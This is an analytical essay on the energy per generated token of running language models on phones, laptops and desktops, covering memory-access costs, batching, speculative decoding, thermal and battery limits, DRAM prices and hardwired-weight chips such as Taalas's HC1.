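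Reading a number from memory takes more energy than doing arithmetic on it because the data has to travel farther. The DRAM chip detects a tiny charge, carries the signal across its own surface and sends it through the package to the processor, which then moves it to the right arithmetic unit. Every stage uses energy to charge and discharge wires. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ per operation and 11.68 pJ to read one bit from memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes 187 pJ, while using it in one multiplication and one addition takes about 1 pJ.

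### Why published figures differ so much

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) gives 2.24 J per token for a slightly smaller model, with 7 billion weights, which is 19 times the 0.118 J calculated above. Li assumes 16 bits per weight instead of 4, which raises the energy by a factor of 4, and 20 pJ per bit instead of 3.7, which raises it by a factor of 5.4. The smaller model slightly reduces the difference.

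Better arithmetic can't lower the 2.24 J that Li describes as a floor, but the figure isn't a physical limit, because quantization cuts the number of bits and better memory cuts the energy per bit. In tests reported in *BitNest* (2026), a Jetson Orin NX, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and other devices, ran a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits on only 1.52 J per token, so memory used at most 13.6 pJ per bit.

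The 3.7 pJ figure is probably too low for a complete device. *LazyWeights* (Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali, 2026) measured how much more power two Jetson boards drew when reading data from DRAM than from on-chip memory. The extra energy was 11.3 pJ per bit on the Orin Nano Super and 4.4 pJ per bit on the older, slower Jetson Nano, so newer memory does not always use less energy per bit. The Orin ran with its clocks fixed at the maximum, which probably raised its figure.

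Much of the variation depends on which parts of a memory read are counted. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the full energy of a memory read on Nvidia's A100 at 13.1 pJ per bit. The memory and its link use 4.6 pJ of this, and moving the bit within the processor uses the other 8.5 pJ. Figures near 4 or 5 pJ usually cover only the memory and its link. At the Orin's 11.3 pJ per bit, the 8-billion-weight model would use 0.44 J per token for memory instead of 0.144 J.

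The formula also leaves out the power a chip draws just by being on, which Karfakis and colleagues add as a separate term that grows with time. The Jetson results show how large this omission can be. Going from 16 to 8 bits per weight halved the bits read for the 7-billion-weight model, but energy per token fell by only 24%, from 1.52 J to 1.15 J. Saving 0.37 J by reading 56 billion fewer bits works out to 6.6 pJ per bit, which fits the other measurements. At that rate, nearly 0.8 J per token did not depend on the size of the weights. The formula's results are therefore best treated as minimums.

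### Long contexts

The KV cache is a small part of the 0.144 J because 1,024 tokens is a short context. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token of context adds about a million bits to every later read. At 36,000 tokens, reading the cache takes as much energy as reading the weights. At 68,000 tokens, reading the cache takes 0.26 J, which brings the total to about 0.40 J per token.

Contexts of that length are now common. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, cite a median prompt of 68,000 tokens in agentic workflows, compared with around 1,000 in ordinary use. They fitted an energy model to measurements of 13 language models on H100s and estimated that an agentic request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Saving the processed prompt and reusing it in later steps removes 93% of the prefill energy. It doesn't reduce the energy used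 by cache reads during decode, so the agentic request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one.

Model designers can shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B does this in groups of four, which makes its cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. The cache affects a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers less than it affects an agent, because it averages 5,000 tokens during the working and adds only about 14% to the energy.

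### How data centers share the read

A data center serves many people at once, so it can batch their requests, loading a block of weights and using it for one token of every request before loading the next block. In a batch of 32, each request accounts for 1/32 of the energy used to read the weights. *SweetSpot* (Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's serving software adds a new request to the running batch as soon as another finishes, which keeps the batch full.

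The requests share only the weights. Each has its own KV cache and needs its own arithmetic. Using the H100 figures from Vartziotis and colleagues for the same 4-bit Llama model, the energy per token is:

| Part | One request | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 441 mJ | 13.8 mJ |
| KV cache, 1,024 tokens | 12.5 mJ | 12.5 mJ |
| Arithmetic | 7.8 mJ | 7.8 mJ |
| Total | about 460 mJ | about 34 mJ |

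Batching cuts the energy by a factor of more than 13. A local device has no other users' requests to batch, and its 0.144 to 0.44 J per token for memory is 4 to 13 times the server's total. The upper end is the fairer comparison, because the 11.3 pJ measured on the Orin, like the H100's figure, includes most of the path through the processor. Both figures exclude idle power and cooling.

Sharing a chip slows each user relatively little. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) measured 11 models on H100 and H200 chips. For models that use all their weights for every token, going from 1 request to 32 lengthened the wait between tokens by only 9 to 34%. An H100 can do about 316 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but decoding for a single user needs only about 10 per byte, so the arithmetic units have ample spare capacity to serve other users.

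Batching works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. If 32 requests picked their experts at random, the batch would need about 87% of them, 14 times as many as one request needs. Batching would cut the energy per request for reading experts by a factor of 2.3 instead of 32. Real requests overlap more than random ones, and larger batches save more, but a local device is still at less of a disadvantage with this kind of model. Ma and colleagues found that the wait between tokens grew 2.5 to 4 times for mixture-of-experts models in batches of 32.

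Batch size can affect energy per token more than the memory's efficiency does. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a large model on three kinds of memory with equal bandwidth. When each user needed more than 20 tokens per second, batches stayed small, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind in data center chips, produced 12 to 15% more tokens per joule than the graphics memory GDDR7. At lower speeds, GDDR7's larger capacity allowed bigger batches, and it produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM despite using 1.4 times the energy per bit.

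### What a single user can recover

A local device can use speculative decoding to generate more than one token each time it reads the model's weights. A method that takes little compute proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If it accepts three guesses, it produces four tokens from a single read.

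On data center chips serving one user, Ma and colleagues found that the best speculative decoding method for each model saved a median of 54% of decode energy. The savings were 54 to 77% for the six models that use all their weights and 15 to 39% for the five mixture-of-experts models. These tests used coding prompts. Every method guessed less accurately in ordinary conversation, so a typical user would save less. Savings are also smaller in larger batches, where requests already share each read of the weights. For Qwen3-14B, the saving fell from 54% for one user to 18% in a batch of 64. Speculative decoding therefore narrows the gap between local devices and data centers but doesn't close it.

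Results on small devices have been mixed. The phone system in *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) cut energy use by a factor of 1.35 to 4.18 compared with the same AI processor without guessing, but by a factor of only 1.42 to 1.85 with a model of 3 billion weights. Sanyal and colleagues took guesses from text the model had already seen, which requires no second model, and got 1.7 to 2.4 tokens per pass. The method in *BitNest* cut energy use by 37% compared with running the 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, but by only 17% compared with 8 bits.

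Making the guesses also uses energy. *EdgeXpert* (2026) notes that a separate guessing model has to be fairly large to guess well, and that a low-precision copy saves little because models on small devices already run at low precision. It instead attaches one small extra block to the main model. Phone chips are also worse than data center chips at checking many guesses at once, and in the *Lever* (2026) tests, the check took noticeably longer with each added guess. Wrong guesses can cancel the whole benefit. In *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026), two guessing methods made a 13-billion-weight model faster but raised its energy use. For an ordinary conversation on a local device, an energy saving of 1.5 to 2 times seems realistic.

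A device can also run several lines of reasoning at once, so that one user fills a batch. Hao and colleagues noticed that the matrix unit in a Snapdragon chip multiplies 32 rows at a time, but writing one token fills only one row. When they had the phone write several answers in parallel and pick the best, small models could match or beat larger ones on some tasks.

In the 8-billion-weight example, eight parallel attempts would share one read of the weights but need eight KV caches and eight times the arithmetic. At 3.7 pJ per bit and the H100's efficiency, each step would take about 0.26 J instead of 0.155 J, or 1.7 times the energy of a single attempt. This uses less energy than running a model twice the size, but it helps only if there is a good way to choose among the attempts, such as running the code or checking the sum. It doesn't help with a single long chain of reasoning, where each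 step builds on the last.

### How far memory energy can fall

The energy efficiency of ordinary DRAM improves slowly. *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.6 pJ per bit for the HBM in Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and 5.74 pJ per bit for the HBM in its B200, announced in 2024. That is a 13% reduction in about four years. If phone memory improves at the same rate, it will use about 30% less energy per bit in ten years. This is a rough extrapolation from two data points for a different kind of DRAM, but both kinds store bits in the same way.

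Reading fewer bits gives a similar one-time gain. Some values occur much more often than others in quantized weights, so a code that gives common values shorter labels can shrink the model without changing any weight. Sanyal and colleagues shrank models by 6 to 21% this way. With a quantization method designed to suit the code, their models were up to 31% smaller than models of similar quality in the best standard format. They designed a small circuit to expand the weights as they arrive from memory and calculated that it would cut energy per token on the Orin by 9 to 38%. They have tested the circuit on a programmable chip but have not built it into a processor.

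Putting DRAM on top of the processor shortens the distance data travels between them. Karfakis and colleagues cite a 2020 design whose link between stacked memory and logic used only 0.88 pJ per bit. That figure covers only the link, not the energy the DRAM uses to read each bit from its cells.

A simulated A100-sized chip with stacked DRAM and the A100's existing logic technology was projected to produce 1.85 times as many tokens as the A100 under a power limit of 250 W instead of the A100's 400 W, or about three times as many per rated watt. The best design for decode had no large shared on-chip memory, since reading from stacked DRAM took so little energy.

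*Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less hopeful result from simulating a processor with DRAM chips standing on edge on top of it and coolant flowing between them. With connections that manufacturers have already demonstrated, the design's bandwidth was only 2.6 TB/s, compared with 8.9 TB/s for HBM beside the processor. With projected connections, it was 45.2 TB/s, compared with 14.9 TB/s for HBM.

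Their power figures suggest that stacking would save much less energy than it would gain in speed. Each DRAM chip draws 13.7 W to deliver 418 GB/s, which is 4.1 pJ per bit, even though the data travels only a very short distance. That is only slightly below the 4.6 pJ that Karfakis and colleagues give for the A100's memory and link. Most of the remaining energy is probably spent inside the DRAM. Stacking would make a model faster wherever bandwidth is the limit, but it saves energy only by removing the link and the long routes across the processor. On a device like the Orin, where the full path takes 11.3 pJ, that could cut the energy by a factor of two or three. Heat is also a problem, because DRAM needs refreshing twice as often above 85°C, and a phone can't be cooled by pumping liquid between its chips.

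The biggest projected saving comes from keeping the whole model on the processor. Ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM) is too bulky for this, and its energy per bit rises with capacity because the wires get longer. Lee, Yang and colleagues estimate that SRAM in 7 nm technology takes 0.5 pJ per bit at 40 MB and 2.78 pJ at 1 GB. They also simulated a denser memory that manufacturers could build in layers above the transistors, among the chip's wiring. At 1 GB, it takes 1.08 pJ per bit in 7 nm and 0.77 pJ in 3 nm.

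In a simulation of an edge device running a model with about a billion weights at 4 bits (486 MB), raising the on-chip memory from 8 MB to 256 MB cut decode energy by up to 30%. At 1 GB the whole model fit on the chip, reads from DRAM fell by more than 90%, and decode energy fell by 75 to 80%. The study treats 256 MB as the practical near-term limit for small devices and the 1 GB result as an upper bound. For short prompts, the extra memory did not help prefill and sometimes raised its energy.

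Larger on-chip memory can also waste power when idle. In simulations by Atmer and colleagues, leakage from SRAM made bigger buffers use more energy overall. However, they modeled old 45 nm technology and left out the energy used by external memory, which is the main energy a large buffer saves. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a whole model should be stored on the chip. The layered memory would use transistors that leak much less.

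The table shows what these figures would mean for the 38.9 billion bits that Llama 3.1 8B reads per token:

| Memory | Energy per bit | Memory energy per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 11.3 pJ | 0.44 J | Measured |
| Jetson Nano | 4.4 pJ | 0.17 J | Measured |
| Upright DRAM on logic | 4.1 pJ | 0.16 J | Projection |
| LPDDR, memory side only | 3.7 pJ | 0.144 J | Published estimate |
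| 4 GB of layered on-chip memory, 3 nm | 0.98 pJ | 0.04 J | Projection |

The last row assumes a model trimmed slightly to fit in 4 GB. Lee, Yang and colleagues considered 4 GB only for a large data center chip, and it is 16 times the capacity they expect a small device to have in the near term. Li proposes building the weights into a chip's circuits, which would avoid reading them altogether, but the chip could then run only one model.

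### Memory headroom and logic headroom

If the best projected on-chip memory reached small devices, memory energy could fall about 4-fold from the published LPDDR figure, or about 11-fold from the energy measured on the Orin. With DRAM alone, a 1.4- to 3-fold reduction over the next decade is more likely. Logic energy could in theory fall further, by 4 to 22 times for a 2024 AI chip on the cautious estimate and about 130 times on the optimistic one.

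For a single user, more efficient logic saves little energy until memory improves. The 8-billion-weight model uses 0.144 J per token for memory and 0.011 J for arithmetic, so logic 20 times as efficient would cut the total by only 7%. Cutting memory energy to a third would reduce the total 2.6-fold. With memory at 1 pJ per bit and logic 20 times as efficient, each token would take about 0.04 J, a 4-fold reduction almost entirely due to memory.

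Better logic would help more with long prompts and parallel lines of reasoning. With eight parallel lines, arithmetic already uses about a third of the energy. If a device kept its whole model on the chip, arithmetic would use more than a fifth of the energy even with one line.

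## What phones, laptops and desktops can supply

An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits uses roughly 0.15 to 0.45 J for each token it generates, almost all of it for memory access. A phone can sustain about 4 W, which would be enough for 9 to 27 tokens per second if nothing else in the phone used power. A gaming PC can draw more than a hundred times as much power, but may have less than three times the memory.

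### Power, heat and batteries

A phone's sustained power depends on how much heat its surface can shed. Still air and thermal radiation together carry away roughly 10 W per square meter for every degree the surface is warmer than the room. A phone measuring 150 by 72 mm has about 0.025 square meters of surface, counting the edges. If all of it were at the 42°C comfort limit in a 25°C room, it would shed:

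0.025 × 10 × (42 − 25) = 4.3 W

On a 35°C day, a phone would shed less than 2 W of heat. The screen and radio produce part of that heat, and a hand or pocket covers part of the surface.

Phones can exceed this for a short time because the body absorbs heat while it warms up. The iPhone 16 Pro can draw about 10 W and the Galaxy S24 Ultra about 12 W. Zou and colleagues found that a phone generating text at full speed passed 42°C within 100 seconds and 45°C within 200.

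Apple (2026) credits a new chip and a vapor chamber for the iPhone 18 Pro's "highest sustained performance in iPhone history." A vapor chamber is a flat, sealed container in which liquid evaporates over the hot chip and condenses in cooler places. It evens out the surface temperature, which brings the phone closer to the 4.3 W limit, but it can't raise that limit much because the surface is no larger.

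Batteries are also growing slowly. According to TechRadar's *We now know how big 'the largest increase in battery life ever'*, the iPhone 18 Pro has a 4,056 mAh battery, 1.45% larger than its predecessor's, and the Pro Max has a 5,391 mAh battery, 11.8% larger. At about 3.9 V, these hold 16 and 21 Wh, so a steady 4 W load would drain them in four to five hours.

Laptops have more surface area than phones, and most have fans. By the same rule, the base of a fanless 13-inch MacBook Air could shed about 20 W at most, and less with its underside on a desk. A gaming laptop can shed 100 W or more, but its battery often can't supply that much for long. Few laptops have batteries above 100 Wh, because airlines restrict larger ones.

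A desktop's power isn't limited by a battery or by how hot it can be to hold. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card draws up to 575 W. A standard US household circuit can supply about 1,440 W continuously, enough for a PC with two of these cards. Running a PC at 600 W all year would take about 5,300 kWh, around half the electricity an average US home uses.

### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read memory, sets a separate limit on speed. Without speculative decoding, a model can't write more tokens per second than the bandwidth divided by the size of its active weights. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-weight model that takes up 38 GB at 4 bits and can write 10 to 11 tokens per second on a Mac with 400 GB/s of bandwidth.

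The table gives approximate budgets for devices on sale in 2026, except for the gaming laptop, which is an older model from the test described below.

| Device | Sustained power | Main limit on power | Battery | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | about 4 W | Skin temperature | 16 Wh | 12 GB | 60 to 77 GB/s in 2024 and 2025 flagship phones |
| MacBook Air, M5 | up to 20 W | Passive cooling | 54 Wh | 16 GB in the base model | 153 GB/s |
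| Gaming laptop, RTX 4050 | 35 W on battery, 75 W plugged in (graphics chip only) | Battery, then cooling | 57 Wh | 6 GB for graphics, 16 GB main | 192 GB/s (graphics) |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | tens of watts | Fans | 72 or 100 Wh | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s |
| Mac mini, M5 Pro | tens of watts | Small case | None | up to 64 GB | 307 GB/s |
| PC with an RTX 5090 | 575 W (card only) | Cooling, then the wall socket | None | 32 GB on the card | 1,792 GB/s |

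The MacBook Pro figures for memory and bandwidth come from Apple (2026), which introduced those models in March. In August, Apple (2026) promoted the M5 Pro Mac mini as an always-on machine for AI agents. The cheaper Mac mini uses the new M6 chip, which has up to 170 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Introduces M6 and M5 Ultra Chips* (2026).

Reading from memory also uses power. Reading 77 GB every second takes 2.3 W at 3.7 pJ per bit, or 7 W at the 11.3 pJ measured on Nvidia's Orin board. A phone with ten times the bandwidth could use it only in short bursts, unless the energy per bit also fell. A plugged-in laptop can supply the 18 to 56 W needed to use the M5 Max's full bandwidth at the same energies per bit.

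### Twenty runs in a row

The sustained-load test by Tummalapalli and colleagues shows how these limits affect speed. Four devices ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits, and received the same 258-token request for a long essay on consciousness. After one warm-up run, each device answered 20 times, pausing one second between answers, so it had almost no time to cool.

The iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40.5 tokens per second, slowed to about 25 by the third run, and settled at 23.7 over the last four runs. At that speed, it read only about 18 GB of weights per second, less than a third of what its memory can deliver, so heat limited it more than bandwidth did.

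The Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at 10.4 tokens per second. Software is a likelier cause of this low speed than hardware, since Tummalapalli and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a phone with the same chip ran a 4-billion-weight model at 10 to 20 tokens per second. They had restricted the software's settings and kept the screen off because earlier runs had slowed the phone much more. With these settings, the phone took 91 seconds to read the prompt and 60 seconds to write the answer.

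The laptop's RTX 4050 sustained 132 tokens per second at 34 W without overheating. The Raspberry Pi with a Hailo-10H accelerator generated 6.9 tokens per second, with almost no variation between runs. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take 72 seconds, which is slow for a conversation but fine for summarizing email overnight.

The power figures cover different parts of each device, so they need adjusting before they can be compared:

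| Device | Settled speed (tokens/s) | Published energy per token | Adjusted energy per token | Reason for the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 23.7 | None | about 0.15 J | Estimated from a 5% battery drop |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 10.4 | 0.15 J | 0.37 J | Includes reading the prompt |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 132 | 0.30 J | about 0.7 J | Covers the whole laptop |
| Raspberry Pi with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 0.27 J | at least 0.5 J | Uses the board's idle power as a minimum |

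The iPhone generated 16,380 tokens in about 11 minutes, and its battery fell by 5%. For a battery of about 14 Wh, that is 2,500 J, or an average of 3.7 W. This is close to the 4.3 W from the surface calculation, but the battery reading is coarse, so the true figure could be quite different.

Tummalapalli and colleagues report that the laptop's battery fell by 12% in under six minutes. At that rate it would last about 45 minutes, not the two to three hours they estimate. The graphics chip drew 34 W, about half of the laptop's total power use.

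The published Hailo figure is probably much too low. The sensor read 1.87 W while the model was running, but the study lists 3.5 W for the same system when idle, and no sensor measured the accelerator's own supply. So the close match between the laptop's and the Raspberry Pi's energy per token is probably a coincidence.

### Where the rest of the energy goes

Reading 1.5 billion 4-bit weights, or 6 billion bits, takes 22 mJ at 3.7 pJ per bit. The published figures of 270 and 297 mJ are 12 to 13 times as high. The difference is easiest to trace on the laptop's graphics chip, because its power measurement has the fewest gaps. The chip used 259 mJ per token, excluding prompt processing.

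Some of the difference comes from reading more bits than the simple estimate includes. Qwen's files in the 4-bit format used on the laptop normally store the output layer at 16 bits per weight. That layer has 233 million weights (151,936 × 1,536), so the extra bits raise the total from 6 billion to 8.8 billion, and reading them all takes 33 mJ.

The reading takes about 100 mJ at the Orin's 11.3 pJ per bit, which includes most of the path through the processor. Arithmetic and the KV cache add perhaps 5 mJ.

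That leaves about 155 mJ per token, or 20 W. The graphics chip draws only 2 W when idle, so most of this probably goes to keeping thousands of circuits powered and clocked at high speed while they wait for data. Some may also go to the laptop's graphics memory, which tends to use more energy per bit than phone memory. The split is approximate because the 11.3 pJ figure comes from a different chip. Still, it fits Zou and colleagues' finding that most of a phone's temperature rise came from the AI processor and very little from the memory chips.

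Engineers could remove much of this. Storing the output layer at 4 bits would cut the bits read by a third. The model would then generate tokens faster, so the overhead per token would also fall by about a third, leaving around 180 mJ. Better clock settings would help too, but mostly on phones. Zou and colleagues' control software improved the efficiency of the processor and memory by up to 65% on phones, 24% on a development board and 12% on a laptop, while keeping the model fast enough for its user. On the laptop, the two changes together would bring the energy to about 160 mJ.

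Using much less energy per token would require a different chip. If the full path took 4.4 pJ per bit, as on the older Jetson Nano, and the overhead shrank to match the memory energy, a token would take about 55 mJ. That is just over a fifth of what the laptop used, but still more than twice the 22 mJ estimate. Speculative decoding could cut the energy by another factor of 1.5 to 2.

Owners would notice only part of the chip's saving, because the screen and other parts also draw power. In tests by Zou and colleagues, the largest saving for the whole device was 11%. A phone used only about 38% more power when it polished text with a local model than when a server did the work. More efficient chips would therefore do more to keep a phone cool and fast than to extend its battery life.

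### What fits in memory

A model needs memory for its weights and context, as well as power. The blogger Martin Alderson argues that most devices have too little memory to run useful agents, such as one that searches email, writes a reply and sends a calendar invitation. He reserves at least 4 GB on a phone and 8 GB on a laptop for the operating system and apps. That leaves at most 4 GB for AI on an 8 GB phone, and at most 8 GB on a 12 GB phone or a 16 GB laptop.

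By Alderson's figures, a heavily compressed model with 3 billion weights takes about 2 GB of memory, and one with 7 billion takes about 5 GB. He finds the larger model vastly more capable, but it doesn't fit on an 8 GB phone. The context takes more memory. He reports that Apple and Google limit the models built into their phones to about 4,000 tokens of context, and he thinks descriptions of an agent's tools could fill that alone. He considers 32,000 tokens the minimum for an agent and estimates that a 7-billion-weight model with that much context would need almost 16 GB for AI alone. He concludes that devices need 24 GB, or preferably 32 GB.

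That estimate is too high for recent models. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose attention heads share keys and values, the KV cache takes only 131 kB per token of context. With 5 GB for the weights, the totals for a model like Llama are:

| Context | KV cache | Weights and cache | 8 GB phone (4 GB free) | 12 GB phone or 16 GB laptop (8 GB free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.5 GB | 5.5 GB | Does not fit | Fits |
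| 32,000 tokens | 4.2 GB | 9.2 GB | Does not fit | Just misses |
| 68,000 tokens | 8.9 GB | 13.9 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would bring the middle row down to 7.1 GB, which fits. Alderson objects that such shortcuts lose precision in the tasks where agents need it most, such as calling tools correctly and reasoning over several steps. He may be right about the 8-bit cache, but his objection is weaker for sharing keys and values, because developers train the model that way from the start. His argument is strong for 8 GB phones and for agents with very long contexts, but much weaker for a 12 GB phone running a short task.

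He also argues that long contexts make local models too slow. His example is a 304 W desktop graphics card running an 8-billion-weight model, which slows from 100 tokens per second to fewer than 10 with 16,000 tokens of context. The lower figure includes the time spent reading the prompt, so it describes the first request much better than later ones that reuse the processed context. However, keeping that context takes up memory that is already short.

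A device can also run a model larger than its memory by keeping some of the weights in flash storage. Zou and colleagues cite PowerInfer-2, a phone system that ran a 47-billion-weight model at 11.7 tokens per second. This works only when the model uses a small part of its weights for each token, because flash is much slower than DRAM.

Apple already uses memory size to decide which phones get its best local model. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026), the model behind Siri's more expressive voices and more accurate dictation needs 12 GB of memory. The standard iPhone 17, which has 8 GB, can't run it.

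### Memory prices

Alderson puts the rise in memory prices at over 300%. Market figures support this for DRAM as a whole. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price must therefore have gone up to about 4.5 times its earlier level:

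4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5

That average includes the expensive memory in data center chips. Prices of ordinary laptop memory have risen less steeply over the past year. A basic memory chip for everyday laptops cost $27.50 in October, more than double its price a year earlier, after nineteen record months in a row (Rojas, 2026).

Demand from data centers, which compete with local AI for memory, is causing the shortage. Manufacturers make data center memory and laptop memory from the same silicon wafers, so making more for data centers leaves less for laptops. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of available DRAM and flash capacity (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

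Device makers have responded by raising prices and holding memory steady. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) reports that both phones have 12 GB of memory, the same as the previous year's models, and cost $100 more. For the standard iPhone 18, due in spring 2027, KB Securities expects 12 GB and the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects 9 GB, according to MacRumors' *2027 iPhone 18 and iPhone 18e to Get 9GB RAM* (2026). If Kuo is right, next year's standard iPhone will also be unable to run Apple's best local model.

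Cheap phones are worse off because memory accounts for up to 64% of the cost of some lower-tier models, according to *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026). IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects total phone shipments to fall by almost 25% over the same two years, to 953 million, and PC shipments to fall to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar drop in orders for phone processors.

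People can still buy a home machine with plenty of memory, but it is expensive. The M6 Mac mini costs $899 with 16 GB, and the M5 Ultra Mac Studio costs $5,499 with 96 GB (Bùi, 2026, *Apple introduces M6 and M5 Ultra chips*). The M5 Ultra is essentially two M5 Max chips joined, so its memory bandwidth is probably about 1,200 GB/s.

IDC expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, because new factories will serve AI and server customers first. Other industry forecasters expect it to end in 2029 or 2030. Many people keep a phone or laptop for several years, so 8 GB phones and 16 GB laptops will probably remain common until the end of the decade, even if chips become much more efficient.

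## Chips that avoid the conventional limits

The limits described so far apply to digital chips that read a model's weights from separate memory and turn their switching energy into heat. Companies and laboratories are developing hardware without one or more of these features. The possible benefit to a local device depends on which part of the energy per token each approach removes.

The table assumes Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, 3.7 pJ per bit for memory, and the H100's peak efficiency for arithmetic. It leaves out the power a chip draws just by being on. The two columns differ only in the size of the KV cache.

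| Change to the chip | 1,024 tokens of context | 68,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 J | 0.42 J |
| Arithmetic takes no energy | 0.144 J | 0.40 J |
| Reading the weights takes no energy | 0.015 J | 0.28 J |
| Both | 0.004 J | 0.26 J |

Perfectly efficient arithmetic would save only 7% of the energy. Removing the weight reads would cut energy use tenfold with a short context but only 1.5-fold with a long one, because the chip would still have to read the cache.

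### Weights built into the circuit

An ordinary chip needs multipliers that work with any weight. If a weight never changes, a designer can build a circuit that multiplies by that one number. Li gives the example of 0.375, which is a quarter plus an eighth. Dividing a binary number by 4 or 8 only shifts its digits, which takes wires but no gates, so the circuit needs only one adder to sum the two results. It uses 16 gates instead of about 250, and the weight never has to be moved because it is part of the circuit.

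Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, has built a chip on the same principle. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B and nothing else. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimeters of silicon, made with TSMC's 6 nm process, and a speed of over 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts the chip's power at about 200 W, which gives:

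200 W ÷ 16,960 tokens per second = 0.012 J per token

That is close to the 0.015 J in the table for a chip that never reads its weights, and 13 to 38 times less than the 0.15 to 0.45 J a local device uses now. The 200 W figure is secondhand. Taalas also lists a 2.5 kW server but does not say how many chips it contains, so a complete system may use more energy per token.

According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas claimed that its HC1 chip runs at 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 on a tenth of the power. Those figures would make the HC1 730 times as efficient when each chip serves one user at a time, but data centers rarely run an H200 that way. With a batch of 32, an H100 needs about 34 mJ per token for memory and arithmetic, roughly three times as much as the HC1. Fixed weights therefore save far more energy on a device with one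 user than in a data center.

At 0.012 J per token, a phone that can sustain 4 W could generate about 340 tokens per second. Fitting the model into the phone is harder. The HC1 uses 6.6 transistors per weight, and a phone's main processor measures only about 100 square millimeters, so a chip of that size with the HC1's density would hold about a billion weights. SiliconANGLE reports that Taalas's next chip, the HC2, targets models of about 20 billion weights. If the HC2 is as large as the HC1, a version the size of a phone's processor would hold about 2.5 billion.

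The context takes up space too. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory, so its KV cache presumably sits on the chip. Taalas measured the speed with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Storing those 2,000 tokens at 16 bits per value in ordinary on-chip memory, which uses six transistors per bit, would take about 13 billion transistors, a quarter of the chip's total. A context of 32,000 tokens would take 200 billion, nearly four times the chip's total. The design suits short conversations better than agents that work through long documents.

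Li's design avoids this problem by keeping the KV cache in the computer's main memory and having the computer's own processor do the work that uses it. Li estimates that at 20 tokens per second the fixed-weight chip would use 1.13 W and the whole system 7 to 12 W. The system would use 0.35 to 0.6 J per token, no better than today's devices. Li's calculated 50-fold saving is for the fixed-weight chip alone and assumes 20 pJ per bit for memory and 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights and the 3.7 to 11.3 pJ per bit used earlier, the saving would be 4- to 12-fold. Li's figures come from a simulation and a prototype on a programmable chip. The prototype reduced the circuitry per multiplier 1.8-fold, compared with 4.9-fold in the simulation.

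### Living with a model that cannot change

A finished Taalas chip can't load a different model. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, which keeps the cost of a new version down. Bajic says the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but Taalas didn't unveil the HC1, which runs that model, until February 2026.

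Two months would be a short delay for a data center that replaces its chips often, but phones stay in use much longer. If small models keep trailing the frontier by 6 to 12 months, a three-year-old phone with a fixed model might be nearly four years behind it. A phone that stores its model in ordinary memory could download a better one. Fixed weights would make most sense for tasks that no longer need better models, such as transcribing speech or translating common languages.

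Owners could still adjust the model a little. Bajic says the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra trainable weights that modify the output of the fixed ones. An adapter can teach a model a writing style or a narrow task, but it can't give an 8-billion-weight model the abilities of a newer, larger one. If a model reliably gave dangerous medical advice, its developer could correct some of that with an adapter or a filter, but could not replace the model without replacing the chip.

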